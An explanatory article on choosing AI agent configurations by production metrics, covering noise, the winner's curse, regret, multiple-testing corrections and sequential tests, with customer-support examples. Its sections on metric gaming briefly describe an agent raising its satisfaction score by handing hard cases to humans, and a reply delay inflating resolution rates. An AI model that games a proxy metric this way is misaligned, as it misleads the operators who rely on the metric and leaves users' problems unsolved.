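# Choosing AI agent configurations by production metrics: the winner's curse and metric gaming

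## How agent configurations are compared and kept

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for people. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search function or a customer database, and acts on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search documents. The teams that run them usually try several versions, rewriting the prompt, swapping the model or adding a tool. They measure the versions on real or test traffic and keep the one that scores best. This method has two known weaknesses. The best score out of many is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates how good the version is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A version can also score higher without doing the job any better, which is called metric gaming.

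### What a configuration contains

A configuration, or variant, is one deployable version of an agent, made up of its model, prompts, tools, memory, control code and settings. The harness is everything in the configuration except the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the prompts, tools, memory, verification routines and control logic through which a model observes its tasks and acts.

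*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes agent configurations at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers. Engineers divide the text the model reads into instructions, step-by-step routines adapted from the manuals of human staff, reply templates, tool descriptions, and a scratchpad for facts from the conversation. Each part has its own version number, and a new configuration combines one version of each. Three versions of each of the five parts would allow 243 configurations.

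Nubank tested ten variants of its agent for questions about undelivered cards with customers. The baseline could only look up help articles and transfer people to a human. Later variants added a routine, access to delivery tracking, a way to detect frustrated customers, and the ability to reissue a card. Nubank used two of the ten to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. GPT-5 did not fetch the customer's data before replying until the team added an instruction to the prompt to do so.

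The parts of an agent configuration interact in ways that are hard to foresee. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tested 81 combinations of models in an agent with two roles, a planner and a solver that could search for answers. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, scored 31.7% when it filled both roles, because as planner it often answered from memory and bypassed the search tools. With Ministral 3 8B, a small and cheap model, as planner and Opus as solver, the score was 74.3%. A team therefore has to measure whole configurations, which gets expensive. Trying 81 combinations on 200 test items each takes 16,200 model calls, according to DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University.

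### Proposing, measuring and keeping

Teams everywhere follow the same basic loop. Someone proposes a variant, the team measures it, and it replaces the current configuration if it scores better by the team's required margin. The next round starts from whichever configuration won.

Much of this work is still manual. At Nubank, domain experts revise one component at a time and run the result on real or simulated conversations. A second language model grades these conversations against a rubric. Variants whose scores hold steady or improve are then tested on a small share of live traffic. The offline round is used as a filter because it is faster than the live one.

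The live round is usually an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users or conversations to two or more variants over the same period and compares the results. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes one in unusual detail, from the company T-Tech, whose agent answers questions about a referral program. In a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, T-Tech compared its old scripted bot with four agents, with about 3,800 customers per arm. The share of conversations that ended without a human operator was 63.3% for the bot and between 78.6% and 85.2% for the agents. An agent running on GPT-5.5 scored highest, but T-Tech wanted its own model for cost and independence, so it took the best of its three in-house candidates, at 84.4%, into a second A/B test against the bot. T-Tech also based that choice on expert reviews, which had found critical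 errors in 0.9% of this candidate's conversations, compared with 3.1% for its closest in-house rival.

Other companies run such tests continuously. One is Intercom, which makes the customer support agent Fin and has since taken the agent's name. Pedro Tabacof, principal machine learning scientist at Fin, told the podcast The Experimentation Edge that one to two dozen experiments are under way at any time and that even a corrected comma in a prompt may be tested. He guessed that 20% to 30% of tests end with the new version in production, but Fin does not track the figure. Fin's customers can now also bundle their own changes and A/B test them against the agent's current configuration, according to Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases*.

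Software can run the loop too. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues call harness evolution, a second agent reads the records of earlier runs and writes the next harness, producing a series h₁, h₂, …, h_K. Each harness attempts n tasks m times. Where tests can check the results, the procedure keeps the harness with the highest average success:

ĥ = the h_k that maximizes R̄(h_k), where R̄(h_k) = (successful runs of h_k) / (n × m)

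T-Tech tried a similar search over prompts alone, scoring 50 candidates on 100 conversations. Such loops reuse the same tasks repeatedly, which creates further problems.

Few public figures are available on how teams compare and keep agent configurations, and most of the detailed ones come from customer support. Gupta and colleagues report Nubank's gains in percentage points but describe the sample only as a large number of interactions. Many teams may have little to publish. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that only 38.7% of teams with deployed agents explicitly compared them with alternatives.

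### Production metrics and what they stand for

A production metric is a number that a team records from real use. For support agents, the main one is the share of conversations that end without a human, which Fin calls resolution rate, Nubank self-service rate and T-Tech automation, though their definitions differ in detail. Teams also measure satisfaction with tools such as survey scores, "did that help?" buttons and the transactional Net Promoter Score, which is based on asking customers right after the contact how likely they are to recommend the company. Other common metrics are repeat contacts, response time, errors and cost per conversation.

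Improving one of these metrics can worsen another. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to humans, which lowers its self-service rate.

These metrics are also proxies for whether the agent solved the user's problem. Fin counts a resolution as confirmed when the user says the answer helped, and as assumed when the user gets an answer and leaves without complaining or asking for a person. A user who leaves silently may have solved the problem or given up, and Tabacof conceded on the podcast that real resolution cannot be measured exactly. T-Tech tracks repeat contacts for the same reason. In its second test, the rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which makes it more plausible that the agent was solving problems and not merely closing conversations, but the satisfaction score did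 not improve.

Comparing agent variants involves three distinct quantities. The measured score is what a variant achieved on the conversations it handled. The true score is what it would achieve on the same metric with unlimited data from the same users and tasks. The target value is what the team wants from the agent, such as solving customers' problems, and the metric captures it only in part. The measured score differs from the true score because of noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, notes that evaluation results in general are noisy estimates of an underlying quantity, but that many publications treat them as the quantity itself. More data narrows this gap but not the gap between the true score and the target value, which exists because the metric is imperfect.

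*Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025) describes an experiment at Intercom that shows the second gap. The company delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations and changed nothing else. The resolution rate rose by up to 2 points, and two confirmatory experiments gave similar results. Most of the rise came from assumed resolutions, as one would expect if impatient users left. But confirmed resolutions also rose, by 0.4 points at the longer delays, and Tabacof's best explanation is that people assume a slower reply took more effort. Under either explanation, the true score rose although the agent was no more capable, and a team that selected on resolution rate alone would have kept the delay. Intercom kept making Fin faster, and when a new variant changes the response time, it now adds another arm to the experiment that holds the delay constant.

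### Noise and the standard error

Suppose that a support agent resolves about 60% of its conversations and that the team tries 20 variants, with 1,000 conversations for each. How far can a measured rate stray from the true score by chance? The usual yardstick is the standard error, the typical size of that chance deviation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a success rate p over n independent trials:

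standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) ≈ 0.0155

The standard error is 1.55 percentage points. About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so a variant with a true score of 60% will usually measure between 57% and 63%. Halving the standard error takes four times the traffic. The difference between two variants includes the noise of both, so its standard error is √2 × 1.55, or about 2.2 points.

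Part of this noise comes from which users arrive. One variant may happen to get more people who want a delivery date, and another more people with a disputed charge. The model adds randomness because it picks its words partly by chance, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, isolated this second source by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst runs of an identical configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied when the model's temperature, which controls how freely it samples words, was set to zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors and slow or unstable outside services as sources of randomness.

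The standard error formula already covers both the variation between requests and the agent's own randomness. It gives 1.55 points whether 60% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, or every request has a 60% chance of success. The distinction matters when a team wants to reduce the noise, because running each task in a fixed test set several times and averaging the results reduces only the part that comes from the agent's randomness. In Miller's worked example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs removes more than two thirds of it. Repeated runs are often worthwhile, because Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, their own randomness usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does.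 A team can't repeat runs this way on live traffic, because a customer normally asks once and gets one variant.

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, which fails when one user has several. A customer who writes three times about the same lost card adds three conversations to the count but much less than three conversations' worth of evidence. In the extreme case where every user has two conversations and both always end the same way, 1,000 conversations give only as much information as 500, and the standard error grows from 1.55 to about 2.2 points. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for such groups. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, they were three times as large as the unclustered ones. T-Tech computed its margins of error by resampling whole customers, with all their conversations.

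Traffic also changes over time. Tabacof observes that people who write at peak hours differ from those who write in the early morning and ask different questions. Seasons, marketing campaigns and outages at the model's provider also have an effect. Random assignment over the same period controls for most of these differences. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) explains that both groups are then exposed to the same seasonality and campaigns and a comparable mix of issues.

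Scores from different periods are not directly comparable. T-Tech's chosen agent had an automation rate of 84.4% in the nine-day trial, 80.8% in the subsequent A/B test, and between 84.4% and 87.8% in each of the four full weeks of monitoring after launch. Each figure is based on thousands of conversations, so the plain standard errors are well below one percentage point and sampling noise explains little of the variation. A different mix of requests may explain some of it, although the old bot scored 63.3% in both tests. A team that compares this month's variant with the incumbent's score from last month could easily mistake such a shift for progress.

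Noise matters more when a team is looking for smaller improvements. A single test at Intercom typically adds only a fraction of a point to the resolution rate (Mykhailov, 2026, *How Honeycomb Helped Intercom Transform the Way They Observe and Operate Fin.ai*). With 1,000 conversations per variant, the standard error is 2.2 points, too large to detect such a gain. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 480,000 conversations per variant. Intercom's agent Fin can supply that many because it produces millions of samples in a few days, but most teams cannot. The A/B test of a support assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) is more typical, with about 1,300 users per arm. The share of people who solved their problem without human help rose by 5.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from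 −2 to +12. The gain was smaller when the test expanded to more traffic.

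## Why the best-scoring variant disappoints

### Twenty identical variants

Take the 20 variants with 1,000 conversations each, and suppose that all of them have a true score of exactly 60%. Their measured rates still scatter around 60% with a standard error of 1.55 points, and the team keeps the highest. The highest almost certainly lies above 60%, because otherwise all 20 would have to come out at or below it, and the chance of that is about one in a million. On average, the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore measure about

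60% + 1.87 × 1.55 points ≈ 62.9%

On new conversations it will fall back to 60%. The team will have reported a gain of 2.9 points and received nothing.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a real test of this kind. In March 2025 the researchers entered two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069. The difference was within the margins of error of about 20 points either way, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. A company that published only the better score would have gained those four places by luck.

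### How much of the lead is real

Variants usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. To work out how much, let the true scores of K variants follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and let each measurement add independent normal noise with standard deviation e. Measured scores are then normal too, with variance s² + e², because the variances of independent quantities add up. Write κ(K) for the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is

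measured lead = κ(K) × √(s² + e²)

A high measured score comes partly from a high true score and partly from lucky noise. On average the two contribute in proportion to their variances, so the share of the lead that is real equals the reliability:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

Multiplying the lead by the reliability gives the real part. The rest is the inflation, meaning the winner's measured score minus its true score:

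real lead = κ(K) × s² / √(s² + e²)

inflation = κ(K) × e² / √(s² + e²)

In the example, e² is 2.4. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability is 1/3.4, or 29%. The winner then leads the average variant by about 3.4 points, of which 1.0 is real and 2.4 are luck. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the reliability is 79%, and 5.0 of the winner's 6.3 points are real. To tell which case applies, the team needs the other 19 scores as well as the winner's. Their variance estimates s² + e², and the team can calculate e² from the sample size and subtract it to estimate s².

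Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They point out that it is the breeder's equation from animal breeding, in which offspring keep only a fraction of the selected parents' lead, and that fraction is the trait's heritability.

They also checked the formula against data. Small Qwen models wrote four new versions of an instruction per round, for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and the researchers scored every version on 600 held-out items. They split these items many times, picked each round's best version on one part and measured its lead again on the other. Given the actual spread and noise, the formula predicted the real share of the lead with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 items. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's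 lead was real, depending on the setting. The formula overestimated the real share where a few versions were extremely bad, because such outliers widen the spread of true scores but do not help to tell the good versions apart.

Teams usually report the gain over the incumbent, not over the average variant. If the incumbent runs in the same test and the team did not choose it on the same data, its error averages zero, so the gain is overstated, on average, by as much as the winner's score. With s = 1 and an incumbent as good as the average variant, the team would report a gain of 3.4 points and get 1.0. The incumbent's error still matters in any single test, because an unlucky result for the incumbent makes all 20 variants look better.

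### How sample size, the number of variants and correlation change the result

More data per variant lowers the winner's measured lead and raises its real lead. For 20 variants with s = 1 point, the formulas give:

| Conversations per variant | Standard error | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
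| 16,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The team with the smallest samples would therefore report the largest improvement but get the smallest one. When noise is larger than the true differences between variants, the overestimate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Once the true differences are larger than the noise, it is inversely proportional to the sample size itself.

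Adding variants raises the real lead and the inflation by the same factor, since κ(K) multiplies both, and doesn't change the reliability. Going from 20 to 50 variants at 1,000 conversations each raises the real lead from 1.0 to 1.2 points and the inflation from 2.4 to 2.9.

For a given amount of noise, the inflation is greatest when all variants are equally good. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) proves a related result. If none of a company's variants is truly better than a fixed rival, the top scorer is most likely to beat any given score when all of them are exactly as good as the rival. κ(K) × e is therefore an upper limit on the expected inflation, and a team can use it to check whether luck explains a disappointment. For example, T-Tech's chosen support agent scored 3.6 points lower in its second test than in its first. It was the top scorer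 of three in-house candidates, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so its expected inflation was at most about half a point, and selection explains little of the fall.

Correlated errors reduce the inflation. When all variants answer the same test questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score together without changing the ranking. Only the part of the noise that differs between variants can produce a false winner. If half of the noise variance is shared by all variants, the inflation in the best score among 20 identical variants falls from 2.9 to 2.0 points.

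In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared testing configurations on the same questions with testing them on different ones. Their eight configurations of one Qwen model differed in temperature, in whether the prompt contained worked examples and in whether the model reasoned step by step. All eight had answered 4,000 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, so their true accuracies on that set were known. The researchers then simulated small tests of 64 questions. When all configurations answered the same 64, the winner's measured accuracy exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. When each answered eight different questions, the excess was 18.9 points, about six times as much. Smaller samples explain a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight, and much of the rest comes from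 losing the shared questions. In a live A/B test, each conversation goes to only one variant, so a team can't reduce the bias by testing all variants on the same conversations.

In the same data, the normal approximation predicts too much inflation when there are very few questions, especially if all configurations score close to 100%, because scores then have little room to rise. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where configurations scored around 90%, it predicted inflation of 13.1 points with eight questions per configuration, but the actual figure was 8.2. Across all the tests that Viakhirev and colleagues simulated, the median ratio of actual to predicted inflation was 0.60 with a total budget of 16 items and 0.96 with 1,024.

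A large pool of prompts may also contain fewer distinct candidates than its size suggests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studied pools of 105 to 111 prompts for text classification and found that they behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts written by a language model added the least variety. The inflation still reached 8.8 points on one task with 100 prompts and 100 test items. But a correction that treated every prompt as an independent draw overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction.

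### The auction winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and regression to the mean

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971 to explain why oil companies earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) sets out their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. The rights to a tract are worth the same to every bidder, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued.

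Thaler also describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. They guessed $5.13 on average, yet the average winning bid in 48 auctions was $10.01. The evidence from the oil industry is less clear. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, while another, using different interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies would have made a profit.

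In the auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one object, whereas a team choosing between agents estimates the value of each of many variants. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that the same formula covers both cases. The auction corresponds to the case of equal true scores, because all bids concern the same object, so the winner is the bidder with the largest error. A bidder can lose money, and can protect itself by bidding well below its estimate when it has many rivals. A team that launches its best-scoring variant doesn't pay a price based on its overestimate, so it suffers only what Thaler calls the milder version of the curse, in which the prize is worth less than the winner expected.

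The team faces the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When a decision maker estimates the value of several options, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. In A/B testing, people often call this the winner's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not require normal distributions. We call the winner W and the truly best variant B.

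1. W's measured score is at least as high as B's, because W won.
2. W's true score is at most as high as B's, because B is the best.
3. W's measured score therefore exceeds its true score by at least as much as B's measured score exceeds B's true score.
4. For B this difference averages zero, because the test results play no part in deciding which variant is B. For W it must average zero or more.

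Regression to the mean is more general: anything that measures far from the average tends to measure closer to it the next time. This happens even if nobody selects a variant, and it affects the bottom of a ranking as well as the top. In the example with s = 1, the lowest-scoring variant measures 3.4 points below the average, but its true score is only 1.0 point below. On new data it will gain about 2.4 points even if the team changes nothing. A team that rewrites its worst variant's prompt and tests it again is likely to credit the rewrite with this gain.

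### Whether an inflated winner was the wrong choice

It is tempting to conclude from an inflated score that the team chose the wrong variant. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of randomized experiments in business, separate three quantities that this inference confuses:

selective curse = winner's measured score − winner's true score

global curse = winner's measured score − true score of the truly best variant

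regret = true score of the truly best variant − winner's true score

The selective curse is the same as the inflation. It matters to a team that wants to forecast how the winner will perform. Regret is what the team loses by not having picked the best variant. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the identity

selective curse − global curse = regret

When the 20 variants are identical, both curses are 2.9 points, and regret is zero because no variant is better than the winner. With s = 1, the best of the 20 has an expected true score of about 61.9%. The winner has a measured score of 63.4% and a true score of 61.0%, so the selective curse is 2.43 points, the global curse is 1.58 and the regret is 0.85. With s = 3, they are about 1.3, 0.7 and 0.6.

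Expected regret in this example never exceeds 0.9 points, whatever the spread of true scores. Picking the wrong variant makes little difference when the variants are similar, and noise rarely hides the best one when they differ a lot. In the MMLU-Pro simulation by Viakhirev and colleagues with 64 shared questions, the winner was on average only 0.4 points worse than the best configuration, while its score was inflated by about 3.5 points.

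The top scorer is also the best available bet if the team measured all variants equally precisely and had no reason beforehand to expect more of one than of another. The expected true score of each variant is then

average score + reliability × (measured score − average score)

Since the reliability is the same for all variants, this calculation pulls every score towards the average but leaves the order unchanged. The winner may well not be the best variant, but it is still a better bet than any other. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likewise says that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision.

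In an example by Smith and Winkler, three options have true values a fixed distance apart. As that distance grows, the inflation shrinks and the decision maker picks the best option more often. If the distance is zero, the inflation is 0.85 standard errors and each option has a one in three chance of being picked, though the choice makes no difference. At a distance of one standard error, the inflation is 0.54 standard errors and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard errors, these figures are 0.21 and 92%. The figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced Smith and Winkler's original, incorrect ones.

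Correcting the winner's score, for instance by shrinking it towards the average, gives a better forecast of its performance but doesn't necessarily help in choosing the best variant. In simulated experiments with two variants, Berman and colleagues found that picking the one with the higher raw average gave the lowest regret. Methods that set aside part of the data to estimate the winner's value leave less data for finding the winner.

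### When the top scorer is not the best bet

When some variants are measured more precisely than others, the one with the highest score may not have the highest expected true score. Suppose the average variant scores 60% and s is 1 point. Variant A scored 62.5% over 10,000 conversations, and variant B, which the team added late, scored 64% over 200. A's reliability is 81%, so its expected true score is 62.0%. B's reliability is only 8%, so its expected true score is 60.3%, and A is the better choice.

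Noisy variants are more likely to come first in any ranking of raw scores. Arbuzov calculates that among ten bidders for the same object, one with a perfect estimate wins only about one auction in 500, because all nine others would have to guess too low. A precisely measured variant would come first just as rarely among nine noisy ones of equal quality. Variants with small samples are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings. Variants whose results are erratic for other reasons also reach the top more often.

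Different prior expectations have a similar effect. Suppose earlier tests suggest that variants on a cheaper model average 57% and those on the current model average 60%. With 1,000 conversations per variant and s = 1, a cheaper-model variant that scores 63.5% has an expected true score of only 58.9%, while a current-model variant that scores 62% has an expected true score of 60.6%.

Switching costs matter because the team can also keep its current agent. Berman and colleagues distinguish "pick-the-best" experiments, which have no default, from "champion-challenger" experiments, in which a new version has to beat one already in use. Inflation does little harm in the first kind, because it doesn't change the order of the variants, but it can lead to a bad decision in the second. Suppose a new agent uses a more expensive model, and the team would accept the extra cost if the gain were at least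 2 points. A measured gain of 3.4 points seems to justify the switch, but the expected real gain of 1.0 does not. The team should keep its current agent, even though the top scorer is still the best of the new variants.

The incumbent can be the better choice even without any switching cost if most proposed changes are harmful. Hu and Tang give the condition for a simple case. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, and let the errors in the measured gains be independent. Adopting the top scorer then improves the expected result only if

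measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

If changes are neutral on average, μ is zero and any positive measured gain is enough to favor a variant. Suppose instead that the 20 variants are on average 1 point worse than an incumbent whose true rate the team knows precisely. With s = 1 and 1,000 conversations per variant, the measured gain must exceed 2.4 points. The best-scoring variant will typically measure 2.4 points above the incumbent but actually be about as good. If the variants are on average 2 points worse, the best-scoring one will typically measure 1.4 points above the incumbent but actually be 1.0 point worse.

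This can happen even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang also consider a change whose true effect is a loss of one standard error. It has a 16% chance of appearing to be an improvement. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the team sees an average gain of about half a standard error. Accepting only positive results creates this bias even though the measurement is unbiased.

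Proposed changes are more likely to do harm when the incumbent is already good. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to 13.5 points. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction, 5% of its rewrites helped on one task. On another task, 45% helped, but only 5% helped by more than 2 points. Production teams also mostly start from a competent incumbent, although their experts may propose better changes than a small model does. Tabacof guesses that most of Fin's tests do not end in a launch. That is consistent with most changes bringing no clear benefit, but we can't infer from it how many do harm. A team can estimate μ and s only from its own past tests.

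## Testing whether any variant beats the incumbent

### False positives among 20 variants

Many teams have no such record of past tests and rely on a significance test instead. The null hypothesis is that the variant is no better than the incumbent. The p-value is the probability of measuring a gain at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally good. A team that tests at the 5% level accepts a variant when its p-value is below 0.05. In the running example, the variant and the incumbent each handle 1,000 conversations, and the standard error of the difference is 2.19 points. A one-sided test, used to detect only improvements, then requires a measured gain of 1.645 × 2.19 = 3.6 points.

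A variant exactly as good as the incumbent passes this test 5% of the time, which is a false positive. A team that tests 20 such variants should expect one. The probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests is the family-wise error rate. For m independent tests at level α it is

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

If no variant is better than the incumbent, 20 tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. This assumes that each variant has its own comparison group. Usually all variants share one group of incumbent conversations, which lowers the chance to about 34%. The average number of false positives is still one, but they tend to occur together, because many variants pass the threshold at once when the incumbent scores low by chance.

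The test only checks whether a variant's true score on the metric is higher than the incumbent's, so it doesn't protect against metric gaming. For example, Intercom's delayed replies would pass the test given a large enough sample.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. With 20 variants, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which requires a measured gain of at least 6.2 points. The family-wise error rate is then at most 5%, no matter how the results are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

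Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, but can accept more variants than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The first step is identical to Bonferroni's, so the two procedures always agree on whether any variant passes, and Holm's has no advantage for a team that wants a single winner.

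The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted variants. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × α/m, finds the last one in the list that is within its limit, and accepts that variant and all those ranked above it. Suppose these are the five best of 20 variants and the other 15 have p-values above 0.05:

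| Variant | Measured gain | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 5.8 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| C | 5.4 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| D | 5.2 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| E | 4.1 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni and Holm accept only A, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts A, B, C and D. If no variant is better than the incumbent, every acceptance is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate and Benjamini-Hochberg is as safe as the other two. When some variants really are better, it allows more false positives, because a few among many true positives are still a small share.

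Schultzberg (2026), who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, argues for Bonferroni in product tests in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*. The paper is mainly about tests with several metrics, but the arithmetic is the same for several variants. Statisticians developed false discovery control for genomics, where researchers test thousands of hypotheses and expect many real effects. Most product changes have no effect, and each false positive leads a team to launch something useless. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) argues for false discovery control, because if each test is weighted by the cost of implementing the change, the false discovery rate becomes the expected share of wasted investment. That suits a company that launches many changes a year. A team that launches one variant out of 20 has more use for the family-wise error rate, which Bonferroni controls, because it has no other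 launches over which to average its mistakes.

Teams can also overcorrect by counting tests that need no correction. Schultzberg separates success metrics, at least one of which must improve, from guardrail metrics, none of which may get worse. For example, a support team might require a higher resolution rate without a fall in satisfaction. An extra guardrail can only block a launch, so it adds no false launches and needs no correction. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the right significance threshold for each success metric is 0.05/2 = 0.025, six times the threshold of 0.05/12 that comes from counting all twelve metrics. With 20 variants and two success metrics, the threshold is 0.05/40.

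These procedures cover tests that a team analyzes together, but a team that tests new variants every month also accumulates errors over the years. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) notes that controlling each test's false-alarm rate does not control the false discovery rate across all the tests, and proposes a procedure for an ongoing series of tests against a default.

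### Checking the results every day

Checking a live test every day and stopping as soon as the variant passes raises the false-positive rate. The measured gain of a variant with no real gain fluctuates around zero during the test, and each check is another chance to stop when it happens to be high. If the team checks after each tenth of the data, the false-positive rate of the one-sided 5% test rises to about 17%. Ten independent checks would raise it to 40%, but each check reuses the data from the earlier ones. With no limit on the number of checks, a variant with no real gain is certain to pass eventually.

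*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Knowledge at Wharton's article about the research, *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics*, gives a figure of 57%. According to the paper, stopping this way raised the false discovery rate among the affected experiments from 33% to 40%.

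Anytime-valid tests let a team check as often as it likes. They work like a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the team knows that the incumbent resolves 60% of conversations, and bets that the variant resolves 65%. It starts with a stake of 1. After every resolved conversation it multiplies the stake by 0.65/0.60, and after every unresolved one by 0.35/0.40. If the variant in fact resolves 60%, the average multiplier is

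0.60 × (0.65/0.60) + 0.40 × (0.35/0.40) = 1

The bet is then fair. A gambler who enters a fair game with 1 dollar, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter how long the game lasts. If the team accepts the variant when the stake reaches 20 dollars, the false-positive rate across all checks is at most 5%. With 20 variants, a Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold for each one to 400 dollars.

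If a variant's true resolution rate is 65%, the stake reaches 20 after about 570 conversations on average. At a true rate of 62%, the stake tends to shrink because the team bet on too large an improvement. Practical versions spread the stake over many possible rates and allow for noise in the incumbent's score.

This freedom reduces statistical power, the probability that the test accepts a variant that is better. A team that can plan its checks in advance may do better with a group sequential test, which divides the 5% among a schedule of checks. Spotify uses these tests almost exclusively, according to Schultzberg, because they have more power when data arrive in batches. Both methods control false positives, but neither removes the upward bias in the estimate when a team stops at a high point.

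### Why a stricter test does not cure inflation

Now suppose that one variant is truly 2 points better than the incumbent, with 1,000 conversations for each. It passes the uncorrected test only if it measures at least 3.6 points better, so luck has to add at least 1.6 points. To pass the Bonferroni threshold of 6.2 points, it needs more than 4 points of luck. Let δ be the true gain, d the standard error of the difference and t the required gain. The average measured gain among passing results is

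average gain when accepted = δ + d × φ(u) / (1 − Φ(u)), where u = (t − δ)/d

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a true gain of 2 points, the formula gives:

| Conversations per variant | Test | Required gain | Chance of passing | Average measured gain if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | uncorrected 5% | 3.6 | 23% | 4.9 |
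| 1,000 | Bonferroni for 20 | 6.2 | 3% | 7.0 |
| 4,000 | uncorrected 5% | 1.8 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | Bonferroni for 20 | 3.1 | 16% | 3.7 |
| 16,000 | uncorrected 5% | 0.9 | 98% | 2.0 |
| 16,000 | Bonferroni for 20 | 1.5 | 80% | 2.2 |

At every sample size, the stricter test inflates the accepted estimate more, and only more data brings it close to 2 points. As with Hu and Tang's single harmful change, the inflation comes from the acceptance threshold, not from picking the highest of many scores.

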